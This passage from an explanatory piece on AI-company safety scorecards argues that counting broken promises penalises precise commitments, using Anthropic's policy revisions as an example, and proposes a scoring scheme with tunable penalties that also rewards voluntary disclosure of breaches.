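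None of the three scorecards mainly measures whether companies keep their promises. The institute says it can't independently verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. A scorecard is therefore most useful for the evidence it collects, which an outsider can use in the four-step procedure.

### The penalty on precise promises

Counting broken promises can favor companies that make vague or easy ones. Anthropic once promised to test its models every three months. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round three days late and had failed to follow its policy exactly in three other ways. A company that had promised to test "regularly" would have had nothing to disclose. Anthropic also made its promise easier to keep that year by changing the interval to six months.

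A list of broken promises, such as ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees*, can't include a company that promises nothing. A company may also have a good reason to drop a promise. The Anthropic employee who led the 2026 rewrite of the company's safety policy said in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements had been distorting its safety work. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in its policy that it won't follow. But it also raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

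One remedy is to score the promises a company has not made. For example, a scorer might list ten promises that every leading developer could reasonably make. A company would gain a point for each promise it kept, lose a point for each it broke, and get zero for each it never made.

| Company | Promises made | Kept | Broken | Share kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 8 |
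| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | None to count | 0 |

A list of broken promises would name only Company A, which has done the most. Under the new score it comes first.

If there were no penalty for breaking a promise, companies could promise everything and lose no points. If a kept promise earns one point and a broken one loses one, making a promise raises a company's expected score only when the chance of keeping it is above 50%. With a three-point penalty, the chance must be above 75%. In general, it must exceed *k* ÷ (1 + *k*), where *k* is the penalty. A heavy penalty suits promises that people rely on, such as a pause, and a light one suits experiments the scorer wants to encourage.

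The Safety Index gave DeepSeek, which has no published safety framework, an F in that domain. It ranked Anthropic first, even though the reviewers criticised the company for weakening its promise to pause. The grades are not entirely consistent, since Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also have no published framework but received a D-, largely because of the Chinese regulations they work under.

Scoring companies on promises they haven't made gives the scorer a good deal of power, because the scorer has to decide which promises to expect. The scorer could take that list from a text that companies have already accepted, such as a joint pledge, or from the topics that California requires a safety framework to cover. Companies would then find it harder to dismiss a low score as a difference of opinion.

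Scorers should also consider how serious a breach was and who revealed it. The penalty should be smaller for a test finished three days late than for a test never run. If outsiders would discover only 30% of breaches, and the penalty for a discovered breach is one point, a company that hides a breach loses 0.3 points on average. The penalty for reporting a breach voluntarily has to be less than 0.3 points, or companies will have an incentive to keep quiet.
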